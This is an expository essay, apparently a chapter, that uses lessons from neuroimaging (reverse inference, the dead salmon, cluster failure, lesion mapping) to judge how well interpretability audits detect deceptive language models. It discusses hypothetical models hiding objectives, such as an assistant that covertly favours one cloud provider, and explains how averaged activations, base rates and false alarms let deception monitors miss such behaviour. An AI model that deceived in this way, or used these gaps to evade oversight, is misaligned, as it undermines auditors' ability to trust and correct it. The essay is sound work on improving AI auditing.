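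Anatomical assumptions are better because researchers can check them separately. *EEG Source Connectivity Analysis* describes using an MRI scan to limit the possible sources to currents in the cortex that run at right angles to its surface, because the cells that produce most of the signal line up that way. If a scan showed that location 3 contained no cortex, s₃ would have to be zero, and (1, 1, 0) would be the only answer left.

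An electrode inside the skull can also help distinguish between possible sources. In the example, an electrode beside source 3 would add the row (0, 0, 1) to L. If it read 0, the answer would be (1, 1, 0), and if it read 1, the answer would be (0, 0, 1). A third scalp sensor would add no information if its reading were only a mixture of the first two. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures start, but each electrode records only the tissue around it, so a seizure that starts between two electrodes can still mislead the surgeons.

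None of this affects EEG's timing much, since voltages reach the scalp almost instantly.

### From neurons to blood

fMRI has much better spatial resolution, but the signal comes from blood, and several steps separate it from the neurons. When neurons become more active, they use more oxygen. Nearby vessels widen, and blood flow usually increases by more than the neurons need. The blood leaving the area therefore contains less deoxygenated haemoglobin, which weakens the magnetic resonance signal, so the signal rises. Researchers call this the BOLD signal, for blood-oxygenation-level-dependent. A typical change is well under one percent.

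The fMRI signal peaks about five seconds after the brain activity that causes it, which limits what researchers can learn about the order of events. A person reading four words a second reads another twenty in that time, so the responses to neighbouring words overlap almost completely. If the signal rises earlier in one region than in another, the first region may have become active earlier, or its blood vessels may react faster.

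A voxel also contains many neurons. In *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* (2008), Nikos Logothetis found that voxels in the 300 most cited fMRI studies of cognition averaged 55 cubic millimetres. He estimated that a voxel of that size held 5.5 million neurons, at least 22 billion connections between them, and 220 kilometres of axons, the fibres that carry the neurons' output. The neuron count looks too high, since his own figure of 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre gives 1.1 to 1.7 million. The smaller voxels common today hold fewer.

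Some of these neurons are excitatory and make other neurons more likely to fire, while others are inhibitory and make them less likely to. Both kinds use energy, so a rise in the signal may come from either. Excitation and inhibition can also increase together, which raises the signal even if the area sends no more output to the rest of the brain.

Logothetis describes an experiment on cats that separated energy use from neuronal firing. One part of the brainstem receives excitatory input from the ear on its own side and inhibitory input from the other ear. Researchers deafened one ear and played a high tone to the other, so the tissue on the deafened side received only inhibition. That tissue used more energy even though its neurons fired less. In other experiments, on monkeys, the blood response to a stimulus was just as strong when the neurons near the electrode had stopped firing entirely.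 Logothetis concludes from this work that the fMRI signal reflects an area's input and local processing more than its output.

But inhibition doesn't always raise the signal. Studies of the human motor and visual cortex found that blood flow and energy use fell with inhibition. The effect seems to depend on the region and on how the inhibition comes about, so researchers can't correct for it with a general rule.

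More recent recordings from macaques show how varied the neurons in a single voxel are. *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity* compared the firing of individual neurons with the fMRI signal while the animals rested. When the signal rose, the neurons most clearly identified as inhibitory all fired more, while the rest split about evenly between firing more and firing less.

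Research on motion shows how this ambiguity can mislead people. In monkeys, most neurons in visual area V5 respond to a particular direction of movement. To test whether the same was true in humans, researchers used an illusion in which a still picture seems to drift after a person has watched something move steadily one way. The signal in V5 was stronger when people saw the illusion, which the researchers took as evidence of direction-selective neurons. But people also pay more attention to a picture that seems to move, and attention raises the signal. When a later study gave people a second task to keep their attention constant, the difference disappeared. Human V5 may well contain such neurons, but the first experiment was not good evidence for them.

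### When the signal falls

Researchers often read a rise in the BOLD signal as more neural activity and a fall as less. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) tested this in 40 healthy people who did mental arithmetic, recalled events from their lives, or did an easy control task with letters. Besides the BOLD signal, the team measured blood flow and the share of oxygen the tissue took from the blood, and used them to estimate how much oxygen each voxel consumed.

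In about 40% of the voxels where the fMRI signal changed significantly, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. For arithmetic compared with the control task, this happened in 31% of the voxels where the signal rose and 66% of those where it fell. A second experiment, with ten people, also found 40%.

In some voxels, the BOLD signal rose during the memory task and fell during arithmetic, although oxygen use rose in both. Oxygen use is proportional to blood flow multiplied by the share of oxygen extracted. In the memory task, flow in these voxels rose by 5.9% and oxygen use by 3.5%, so the share extracted must have fallen by about 2.3%. This left more oxygen in the blood, and the signal rose. During arithmetic, flow fell by 0.5% while oxygen use rose by 1.7%, so the share extracted must have risen by about 2.2%, and the signal fell. A researcher with only the BOLD signal would have concluded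 that activity went up in the memory task and down in arithmetic.

The 40% figure is probably too high. Epp and colleagues classified each voxel by the typical change in oxygen use across the group, without testing whether that change was distinguishable from zero. *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* (2026) reanalysed data from 38 of the 40 people and found that it wasn't in 77.2% of the voxels. The paper also cites simulations in which the signal and oxygen use always moved together, but moderate measurement noise made them appear to disagree in about 40% of voxels.

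Where oxygen use changed reliably, it usually rose, whether the fMRI signal rose or fell. Among voxels where the signal rose, oxygen use reliably rose in 26% and reliably fell in 0.4%. Among voxels where the signal fell, oxygen use reliably rose in 14.6% and reliably fell in 1.7%. The other voxels showed no reliable change in either direction. As one reviewer pointed out, oxygen use in those voxels may not have changed, or the measurement may have been too noisy to detect a change.

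A separate study, *Task-evoked deactivations*, measured glucose instead of oxygen and also found a mismatch. During a demanding task, glucose use rose in some regions where the BOLD signal stayed the same or fell. A fall in the signal is therefore poor evidence that a region is using less energy, though a rise is usually reasonable evidence that it is using more. Neither change shows whether the region is using that energy for excitation or inhibition.

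### Averaging over trials

EEG and MEG researchers also average on purpose. They may play the same sound hundreds of times and average the recordings that follow. Whatever happens at the same moment after every sound remains, and the rest tends to cancel out. If the rest is random noise, the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of trials, so averaging 100 trials improves it tenfold. *Good practice for conducting and reporting MEG research* mentions a study that needed as many as 16,000 trials to detect the auditory brainstem's response. Such averages are reliable enough to help surgeons locate the sensory cortex before an operation.

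But averaging also cancels out some meaningful brain activity. Activity already under way when a sound arrives affects how the person responds, and the same guidelines now reject the old practice of treating it all as noise. Averaging can also create a response that never happened. If a brief response comes 300 milliseconds after the sound on some trials and later on others, the average will show a weaker response that lasts longer than any of the real ones.

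### Averaging over tokens

Activations averaged over a reply lose information in the same way. Suppose one number in a model's activations is +1 at the first token of a two-token reply and −1 at the second. In another two-token reply, it is 0 at both. The average is 0 in both cases. In the notation used for EEG, L is [1/2 1/2], and its null space contains every multiple of (1, −1). The auditor knows L exactly and has no noise, but still can't recover the original values from the average.

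If a model uses 8,192 numbers per token in each layer, one layer's activations for a 100-token reply contain 819,200 numbers. Averaging over the tokens leaves 8,192. If the company then compresses the average to 256 numbers, as Goyal and colleagues did for their lie detectors, the auditor gets one number for every 3,200 that the model computed in that layer. If the compression is linear, the activations can vary along at least 818,944 dimensions without changing the numbers the auditor gets.

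The practical loss is smaller than that count suggests, because activations contain a lot of repetition. Goyal and colleagues' probes did very well on familiar kinds of lie with averages like these. The test from the EEG example also shows what an auditor can learn from an average. An average determines a weighted sum over tokens only if every token has the same weight. An auditor can therefore use it to measure how strongly a feature was present over the whole reply, but not how strong it was at the fortieth token or whether it was stronger at the start than at the end.

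Averaging helps to detect anything that persists. Suppose a signal of strength 0.3 is present at every token, in noise with a standard deviation of 1. The signal would be hard to detect at any one token, but averaging over 100 tokens reduces the noise to 0.1, which makes the signal three times as large as the noise. This assumes that the noise at each token is independent. In a real model it probably isn't, so the improvement would be smaller. The language or subject of a reply should still be easy to detect after averaging, and so should a deceptive tone that persists throughout.

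Averaging works much less well for a brief signal. A signal of strength 5 that appears at only one of the 100 tokens is five times the noise at that token, but averaging shrinks it to 0.05, half the noise that remains in the average. This matters for detecting hidden objectives, because a model may act on one at only a few points. For example, a coding assistant that favours one company's cloud services might write an honest 100-token reply except at the token where it picks which company to name.

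Averages also lose information about which things occurred together. Suppose one number in the assistant's activations rises when the text is about the favoured company, and another rises when the text contains praise. In one reply, both numbers are 1 at the first token and 0 at the second. In another, only the company number is 1 at the first token and only the praise number is 1 at the second. Both replies average (0.5, 0.5), though the first may praise the favoured company and the second a rival. Language models carry information forward from earlier tokens, so the connection may still show in the averages of other numbers, but an auditor can't rely on that.

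Compressing the average loses more information. A common method, principal component analysis, keeps the directions in which the averages vary most. Replies vary a great deal in subject and style, so those differences may take up most of the 256 numbers. A feature that appears in one reply in ten thousand adds little to the overall variation, so the method may discard it even if it is very strong when it appears.

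Averaging activations weakens one of the best arguments for looking inside a model. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can rule out political pandering if no classifier finds users' politics in the activations. This doesn't work for averages, because the full activations could contain the information at every token in values that cancel out when averaged, and then even a perfect classifier would fail.

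Applying a probe to each token and then averaging the scores doesn't necessarily help. Many probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation number by a fixed weight and add up the results. For these, the average of the token scores equals the score of the average activation, so the auditor learns nothing new. The highest token score can reveal a brief signal that the average hides, and the full list of scores also shows where it occurred.

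File size is a weak reason to send only averages. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a 100-token reply take about 1.6 megabytes, less than many photographs. If a company withholds the activations for security reasons, it could still run the auditor's probe on its own servers and return the score for every token.

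## Inferring a mental state from an active region or feature

Even when a scan reliably shows that part of someone's brain became more active, researchers have to infer what the person was thinking or feeling. In one study, people played an economic game and could punish players who had cheated them. A region called the dorsal striatum became more active when the punishment was effective. Earlier studies had linked that region to reward, so the researchers concluded that people find this kind of punishment rewarding.

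Reverse inference is concluding that a mental state is present because a brain region associated with it is active. AI researchers make similar inferences. They break a model's activations into features, which are patterns of numbers that tend to occur with one kind of content, and label each feature according to the text that activates it. If a feature labelled "deception" becomes active during a reply, an auditor may conclude that the model is deceiving someone.

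In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Russell Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of researchers inferring mental processes from active brain regions, and admitted that he had done the same in his own papers. Activity in a region proves that a process occurred only if nothing else activates that region. Otherwise the activity is evidence for the process, and Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence.

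### How much one active region shows

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

odds after the scan = odds before the scan × P(active | process) / P(active | no process).

The fraction on the right is the Bayes factor. It compares how often the region is active when people use the mental process with how often it is active when they don't.

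Many researchers treated activity in Broca's area as a sign of language, and Poldrack calculated how strong a sign it is. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 comparisons between tasks from 749 papers, and looked for activity in a cube 20 millimetres wide in the left frontal lobe. The cube was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language, or 19.1%, and in 199 of the 2,353 that didn't, or 8.5%. The Bayes factor is therefore about 2.3, and by a common convention anything below 3 is weak evidence. If a researcher initially thought a task was as likely to involve language as not, seeing the region active should raise their probability that it did from 0.5 to 0.69.

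Researchers tend to use reverse inference when a result surprises them, so they should start with a probability below 0.5 that the mental process was involved. If the starting probability for language is 0.1, activity in Broca's area raises it only to 0.2. More than half of the comparisons in the database that activated the region did not involve language.

Defenders of reverse inference can point to regions that are more selective. Poldrack found that a cube 4 millimetres wide at the same location had a Bayes factor of 4.5, which would raise a probability of 0.5 to 0.82, while a 40-millimetre cube had a factor of only 1.7. Several regions together may also be more informative than one. If three regions each had a factor of 2.3 and gave independent evidence, their combined factor would be about 12. But connected regions are often active together, so multiplying their factors can count the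 same evidence more than once.

Larger databases also make the estimate of a region's selectivity more accurate. Poldrack and others later used software to search much bigger collections of results, in a project called NeuroSynth. But more data can't make the region itself more selective. If the true Bayes factor for Broca's area is 2.3, adding studies will only bring the estimate closer to 2.3. A database's categories also limit what researchers can infer from it. BrainMap's were broad, such as "attention" and "reasoning", while researchers usually want to infer something much more specific.

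Evidence from behaviour can also make a mental state more probable before the scan is considered. In a study of moral dilemmas, activity in several brain regions suggested that people reacted emotionally to cases such as pushing someone off a bridge to save others. People who judged such an act appropriate also took longer to answer than those who judged it inappropriate, which the researchers attributed to emotional conflict. The response times and the scan together make a better case than the scan alone. Reverse inference can therefore be sound if someone has measured how selective the region is and the conclusion was plausible before the scan.

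### When the activity isn't real

Inferring a mental state from an active region assumes that the region really was active. In 2009 Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. Their paper, *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reported a cluster of active voxels measuring 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

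They had tested each voxel separately and counted it as active if noise alone would produce such a strong result less than once in a thousand tests. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so noise should push about 130 over that threshold. Requiring three active voxels together, as they did, reduces false positives but doesn't keep their rate below a set limit. When they corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even when they allowed a 25% chance of a false positive somewhere in the scan instead of the usual 5%.

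Every major software package already offered such corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. Bennett and colleagues found a correction in 193 of 260 relevant articles published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a finding that 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction.

Researchers can also exaggerate a real effect by using the same data to choose voxels and to measure the effect in them. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) were suspicious because many published correlations between brain activity and personality were above 0.8, which measurement error should have made very rare. A measure's reliability is how closely its results agree when it is repeated. If a questionnaire has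 a reliability of 0.8 and an fMRI measure 0.7, the highest correlation to expect between them is the square root of 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.75, even if the underlying traits are perfectly correlated.

Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 such articles how they had calculated their correlations, and got answers for 53. In 28 of those, the researchers had searched for voxels that correlated strongly with the questionnaire, then reported the correlation for those voxels from the same data. To show the effect, Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with ten people and 10,000 voxels of noise, and kept only the voxels that passed a significance test. With so few people, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.7 to pass, so the remaining voxels looked strongly related to personality although the true correlation was zero.

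The remedy is to choose the voxels with half the data and measure the correlation with the other half. Some of the 28 findings could still reflect real but weaker correlations, if the researchers corrected properly for the number of voxels they searched.

Even researchers who made a correction could get too many false positives. A popular method looked for clusters of active voxels, because noise seemed unlikely to activate a large group of neighbours at once. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested it in *Cluster failure* (2016) by running 3 million group analyses on scans of people at rest, as if the people had been doing a task. The analyses should have found activity 5% of the time. According to Nichols's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) on the NISOx blog, they found it 50% of the time or more when researchers used a lenient threshold to decide which voxels could belong to a cluster. The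 software assumed that noise is correlated over shorter distances than it is in real scans.

Permutation tests did much better. They shuffle the data many times and record the results the analysis gives when there is no real effect, so they need fewer assumptions about the noise.

The original paper implied that the problem affected 40,000 studies, but its authors withdrew this. Nichols estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the lenient threshold and about 13,000 had made no correction at all. A reply, *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, argued that the method fails only with a lenient threshold and that experts already knew this. That seems a little too generous to the method. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) repeated the tests with more realistic pretend tasks, and the standard methods still produced too many false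 positives in some data at the strict threshold, though far fewer than at the lenient one.

### Seventy answers from one set of scans

Researchers who avoid all these mistakes still have many choices to make. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), 70 teams received the same scans of 108 people making decisions about gambles. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses about activity in particular regions, and no two teams used the same method.

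For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result, and for three others only about 6% did. The remaining five were less clear, with between 21% and 37% reporting one. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%.

*Go Figure* objects that people often cite the study as evidence that fMRI results depend on who analyses them, but leave out the other half of the findings. Most teams had produced similar maps of activity before applying a threshold, and combining the maps gave consistent results. Much of the disagreement arose when teams turned their maps into a yes or a no. An auditor should therefore ask a company for a feature's actual scores, since two analysts with nearly identical scores may reach opposite verdicts.

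### A language model that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a version of the salmon experiment on BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers replaced BERT's trained weights with random ones, so nothing it had learned remained. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence, and tested whether the averages were related to the review's sentiment, positive or negative. Some of the averages correlated significantly with sentiment when the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance.

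A standard correction would probably remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. A network with random weights still turns different words into different numbers, so its activations carry information about which words a sentence contains. The probe can learn from labelled examples that some of those words go with bad reviews, so it can classify sentiment even when the network supplies only information about the words.

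The paper's remedy is to compare a trained network with randomised ones. Researchers train a probe on the real network and record its accuracy. They then fill the same architecture with random weights, train a new probe on it, and repeat this many times. The p-value is

(1 + number of randomised networks that do at least as well) / (1 + number of randomised networks).

If 3 out of 100 randomised networks match the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty randomised networks are enough to get a p-value below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained one.

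The test compared the trained BERT with 100 randomised versions. Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised versions. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed. Researchers also trained probes on Pythia-160m, another small model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. For comparison, they kept the model's trained word representations but randomised the layers that process them. Probes on the last layers of the trained model still did clearly better than probes on the randomised version.

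A layer that fails the test may still contain the information, but the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the layer learned to compute anything during training. That is no problem for someone who only wants to sort film reviews, but it should concern an auditor looking for a hidden objective, because a deception probe that works just as well on a randomised network is probably detecting the wording of the replies, which the auditor could read in the transcript.

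The paper separates four ways in which an explanation of a model can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance, such as which examples the researchers used, or they ran many tests without correcting for it.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the kind they allowed fits the model badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: they show that a probe can predict sentiment, for example, and report that the network computes it.

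Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and randomised networks expose many of the mismatches. Non-identifiability is harder to address. According to the paper, it has two causes that need different remedies.

Underspecification means that many predictors fit the available data. If every lie in the training data is about money, a probe that detects talk of money will look as good as one that detects lying. The two will disagree on new data, which is one way a lie detector can fail on new kinds of lie. Researchers can reduce the problem by allowing only simple probes and by collecting examples that distinguish the two, such as honest replies about money.

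A behaviour is overdetermined when a network has several mechanisms that could each produce it alone. In the paper's minimal example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. A researcher who disables B finds that the output is still correct and may conclude that A is the mechanism. Another researcher disables A and draws the opposite conclusion. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, since the two are equally simple. But if the researchers force A to 1 while the input is 0, the output changes to 1, which couldn't happen if only B mattered. The same experiment on B shows that A isn't the only part that matters.

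### Rare lies and false alarms

Suppose an auditor has avoided all these errors and has a detector that flags 95% of deceptive replies and only 1% of honest ones. If the model is deceptive in one reply in 1,000, then 100 of every 100,000 replies are deceptive, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest replies, so only 95 of its 1,094 flags, or about 9%, are correct.

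The detector's Bayes factor is 95, some forty times that of Broca's area, but the odds of deception were so low to begin with that most alarms are still false. The same detector looks very different at other rates of deception:

| Share of replies that are deceptive | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

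A company that tests its detector on equal numbers of lies and honest replies could truthfully report that 99% of the alarms were correct. That figure would be a poor guide to how the detector performs in ordinary use.

If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct. The auditor would need more than 3,000 honest replies without a false alarm to confirm this rate with 95% confidence. A second detector that made its errors independently would also help, since about 90% of the replies flagged by both would be deceptive. But two probes that read the same activations may well make the same mistakes.

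A high AUROC doesn't guarantee good results at a low false-alarm rate, because it averages performance over all possible rates. Suppose a detector catches half of the deceptive replies when the auditor lets it flag 2% of honest ones, but only a fifth when the limit is 1%. Its AUROC could still be above 0.95. If one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, only about 2% of the detector's alarms will be correct at either setting.

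Detectors like these are still useful for choosing what to read. In the example with 100,000 replies, an auditor could read the 1,094 flagged replies and find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. Probes may also be better at this than software that reads only the text. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes with a monitor based on another language model, on agents that sabotaged their tasks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than the monitor did. On one large model the difference was at least 25 percentage points. Results on small models were much less consistent.

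A probe can read a different model from the one that wrote the text. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that did everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase, and then reported on what they had done. The researchers ran the transcripts through a separate, open model and trained three probes on its activations to recognise false claims, omissions and evasive wording. An auditor with black-box access could do the same. But because the transcript is the only information such a probe has about the agent, it can't detect anything that the agent's own model computed but left out of its text.

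Counting alarms without checking them is a poor way to find out whether a model ever deceives. If the false-alarm rate were 1.1% instead of 1%, an honest model would produce about 1,100 alarms in 100,000 replies, roughly as many as expected from the deceptive model in the example. A small error in the auditor's estimate of the false-alarm rate could therefore make an honest model look deceptive or hide real deception.

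### Checking a "deception feature"

Before treating a feature's activity as evidence of deception, an auditor needs to know how often the feature is active in honest replies. Those replies should include some about deception, such as a summary of a fraud trial or advice on spotting phishing emails. If the feature was labelled by reading the text that activates it, it may represent the topic of deception and be active whether or not the model is deceiving anyone.

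The auditor also needs to know how the company found the feature. Suppose its staff compared eight deceptive replies with eight honest ones and searched 100,000 features for one that was active in all the deceptive replies and none of the honest ones. A feature unrelated to deception and active in a random half of replies would match this pattern with probability 1/2¹⁶, or about 1 in 65,000. If all the features were like that, the search would still find one or two perfect matches on average. Testing these on new replies would quickly show that they matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work that found apparently meaningful features even in randomly initialised language models, so a convincing label isn't enough to show that a feature tracks deception.

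It is harder to measure how often the feature is active when the model really deceives. An auditor can tell a model to lie and see whether the feature responds, but lying on instruction may not be the same process as hiding a goal of its own. To infer deception from an active feature, the auditor would also need to know roughly how common deception is in ordinary use, which is often what the audit is meant to find out.

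An auditor with black-box access can't run any of the usual checks on a feature, because they all require some internal signal:

| Check | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Count how often the feature is active in honest replies | The feature's score for prompts the auditor chooses |
| Test the feature on new examples of lying and honesty | The same scores, and replies known to be deceptive |
| Shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest", repeat the search, and see whether it still finds a feature | Activations, or scores for every feature in the search |
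| Repeat the analysis on randomised networks | The architecture and the means to run it with random weights |
| Change the feature and see whether the reply changes, since a model may not use everything it represents | The power to alter activations while the model runs |

Grey-box access can be enough for the first three checks. For a closed model, the last two usually require white-box access or a company willing to run them for the auditor. Randomised networks shouldn't pose much of a security risk, because the company can run them on its own servers and return only the results. Even with full access to the weights, an auditor couldn't tell how many features the company's staff tried before choosing one to present. The auditor would have to get that number from the company's records, or agree on the analysis with the company before anyone looks at the data.

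## Information that can be read out, information that is used, and what lesions show

Suppose an auditor trains a probe that can tell, from a coding assistant's activations, whether the user works for a bank. The auditor can claim that the activations contain this information. A stronger claim is that the model uses it, for example by recommending more expensive services to banks. A still stronger claim is that one part of the model performs a particular operation, such as estimating how much the user can afford. Each claim needs different evidence, and neuroscientists have often made stronger claims than their evidence supported.

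### Decoding a pattern of activity

Many fMRI studies average the signal over a region and check whether it rises during a task. Multivoxel pattern analysis, also called decoding, looks at the pattern across voxels instead. Suppose two voxels respond to horizontal stripes with strengths of 3 and 1, and to vertical stripes with strengths of 1 and 3. The average is 2 in both cases, so the region seems not to distinguish them. But subtracting the second voxel's response from the first's gives 2 for horizontal stripes and −2 for vertical ones.

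*Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) describes the usual decoding procedure. Researchers scan people many times under two conditions, choose a set of voxels, and train a classifier on some of the scans to tell the conditions apart. They test it on the remaining scans, then repeat the process with different scans held back. If the average accuracy is better than chance, the activity patterns in those voxels contain information about the condition. AI researchers train probes in almost the same way, using a model's activations in place of voxels.

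Decoding has revealed information in brain activity that averaging missed. The fusiform face area, a region in the temporal lobe, is named for its strong response to faces. In 2001 a team left that region out of the analysis and could still tell from nearby activity whether people were looking at faces.

Ritchie and colleagues argue that a classifier's ability to read something from a region does not show that the region represents it. They call the opposite view the "decoder's dictum." They count something as a representation only if it carries information and the rest of the system uses that information.

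Information can be read out of neural signals without being used by the neurons that send them. The signals leaving the retina contain everything the brain will learn from a picture, including whether there is a cat in it. A powerful enough classifier could in principle find the cat in those signals, even though the retina doesn't recognise cats. Researchers try to avoid this problem by using linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs. Neurons can do this too, so perhaps other neurons can also read information that a linear classifier can read.

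Ritchie and colleagues reply that even a linear classifier will use any difference between the conditions, whether or not the brain does. In one study, a classifier was 86% accurate at reading motion from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but only 65% accurate from V5, even though most neurons in V5 respond to the direction of movement and fewer than half in V1 do. Later work suggested that the classifier had benefited from a bias in V1's responses that V5 lacks. Ranking the two regions by accuracy would have wrongly identified V1, rather than V5, as the brain's centre for motion.

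Low accuracy can mislead researchers too. Recordings from single neurons in macaques show that some face-sensitive areas strongly represent whose face the animal is looking at, but a classifier given fMRI data from those areas couldn't identify the face.

### Checking against behaviour

If the brain uses the information that a classifier reads, the classifier's output should help predict what people do. *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour* (Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson, 2018) tested this with pictures of living and non-living things. It used scans of 15 people looking at 92 pictures, and of another 15 looking at 118 different ones. Separate groups of 50 people categorised the pictures online as fast as they could.

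A linear classifier draws a boundary between two sets of patterns. The farther a picture's pattern is from the boundary, the clearer the case. If the brain decides in a similar way, people should be quicker to categorise pictures whose patterns are far from the boundary.

In the first set of scans, classifiers using each voxel and its neighbours could tell living from non-living things at 11,745 voxels. Distance from the classifier's boundary predicted reaction times for living things at 6,410 voxels, or 55% as many. In the second set, the counts were 8,824 and 2,015, or 23%. Distance didn't predict reaction times for non-living things anywhere. Classifiers could also tell humans from animals at 4,863 voxels, but distance didn't predict how quickly people made that choice at any of them.

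These results don't show that the brain ignores the remaining information, because the people in the scanner were doing an unrelated task and the method assumes that the brain reads the patterns in much the same way as the classifier. Grootswagers and colleagues point out that a successful prediction doesn't prove that the brain uses the information either. For example, colourful objects might be easier both for a classifier to separate and for people to recognise, even if people rely on activity elsewhere in the brain.

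AI researchers had found the same gap in language models by 2021. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites two results from that year. Ravichander and colleagues found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily reflect how much the information matters to the model's behaviour.

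With a model, researchers can go further and remove the information. Suppose a linear probe reads a property by measuring how far each activation *h* extends in a direction *w*, where *w* has length 1. Replacing *h* with

*h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*

leaves nothing for that probe to read. If *h* is (3, 4) and *w* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). If the model's answers stay the same, it probably wasn't using that direction. It may have a copy of the information in another direction, though, so researchers can train a new probe on what is left and repeat the removal until no linear probe works.

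If the answers do change, the model may have been using the information, or the removal may have damaged something else. Removing a random direction of similar strength is a useful comparison. If that changes the answers just as much, the experiment is not evidence that the model used the information.

### What an injury can show

Since before Broca, neurologists have inferred what a brain region does from what patients lose when it is damaged, though they have to rely on accidents and illness. Suppose a patient with damage to region A can't name objects but can still copy drawings. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, call this a dissociation. It suggests that naming depends on region A, but naming may just be harder than copying and so suffer first from any injury.

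If another patient has damage to region B and can name objects but not copy drawings, the greater difficulty of naming can't alone explain both cases, because it would make naming the more fragile task in both patients. Neuropsychologists call the two cases together a double dissociation and treat them as good evidence that the tasks depend on at least partly different regions.

A double dissociation doesn't show what either region does. Region A might store names, or it might only carry signals between the regions that store them. The inference also depends on knowing which region was damaged and which damage caused the deficit, and that is hard to establish after a stroke.

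### Maps distorted by blood vessels

To find the brain region a skill depends on, researchers often use scans of many stroke patients and test, for each voxel separately, whether damage there is more common among patients who have lost the skill. This method can identify the wrong region because a stroke usually damages many voxels at once, and which ones it damages together depends on the arteries.

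For example, suppose a skill fails if a stroke damages either half of region A. Region B has nothing to do with the skill, but strokes that hit A always hit B as well. Of ten patients who have lost the skill, five have damage to the front half of A, five have damage to the back half, and all ten have damage to B. Ten others, with strokes elsewhere, still have the skill. Because damage to B appears in every impaired patient and in nobody else, while damage to each half of A appears in only half of the impaired patients, a researcher will wrongly conclude that the skill depends on B. A thousand more patients with the same kinds of stroke would only make that conclusion look more certain.

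Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured how large such errors are. They simulated the impairments, because nobody knows for certain where real skills are located. They took scans from 581 stroke patients, chose a voxel, pretended that a skill depended on it alone, and counted every patient with damage there as impaired. They then ran the standard analysis and measured the distance from the true voxel to the centre of the area the analysis identified.

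Across 90,469 voxels, the average error was 15.7 millimetres, enough to place a skill in the wrong lobe of the brain. The errors tended to follow the branches of the arteries. In a more realistic version, a skill depended on a whole area and usually failed if a stroke damaged at least a fifth of it. The average error was then 15.9 millimetres.

Mah and colleagues also simulated a skill that failed after damage to either of two areas, one in the frontal lobe and one in the parietal lobe. Researchers had proposed damage to each as a cause of spatial neglect, in which patients ignore one side of the space around them. The standard analysis pointed mostly to a third area, in the temporal lobe, where an earlier study of real patients had located the cause of neglect. If neglect actually came from damage to either of the two proposed areas, the bias would produce the earlier study's result, though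 this doesn't prove that the study was wrong.

A classifier that used all the voxels together found both areas in the simulation. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* (2024) tested the same pair of areas with other methods, and again those that used the whole pattern of damage did better than those that analyzed one location at a time. In *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, a reply to critics of the original study, Nachev (2014) stresses that researchers need such methods even if they believe a skill depends on a single area, because the shape of strokes causes the problem.

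These methods need hundreds or thousands of patients, and they can't separate things that always occur together. In the example with regions A and B, no analysis could find the right answer without a patient who had damage to B alone.

Ablation avoids this problem in AI models, but someone who compares a model before and after further training is in a position closer to that of a stroke researcher. Training changes many weights at once, and it may be hard to separate the weight changes that explain a change in behaviour from the rest.

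### Birds that lose their song for a day

Neuroscientists who work with animals can choose the location of the damage too. They can also silence a region for a few hours with a drug, which gives the brain less time to adapt than it has in a patient studied months after a stroke. However, sudden silencing causes other problems.

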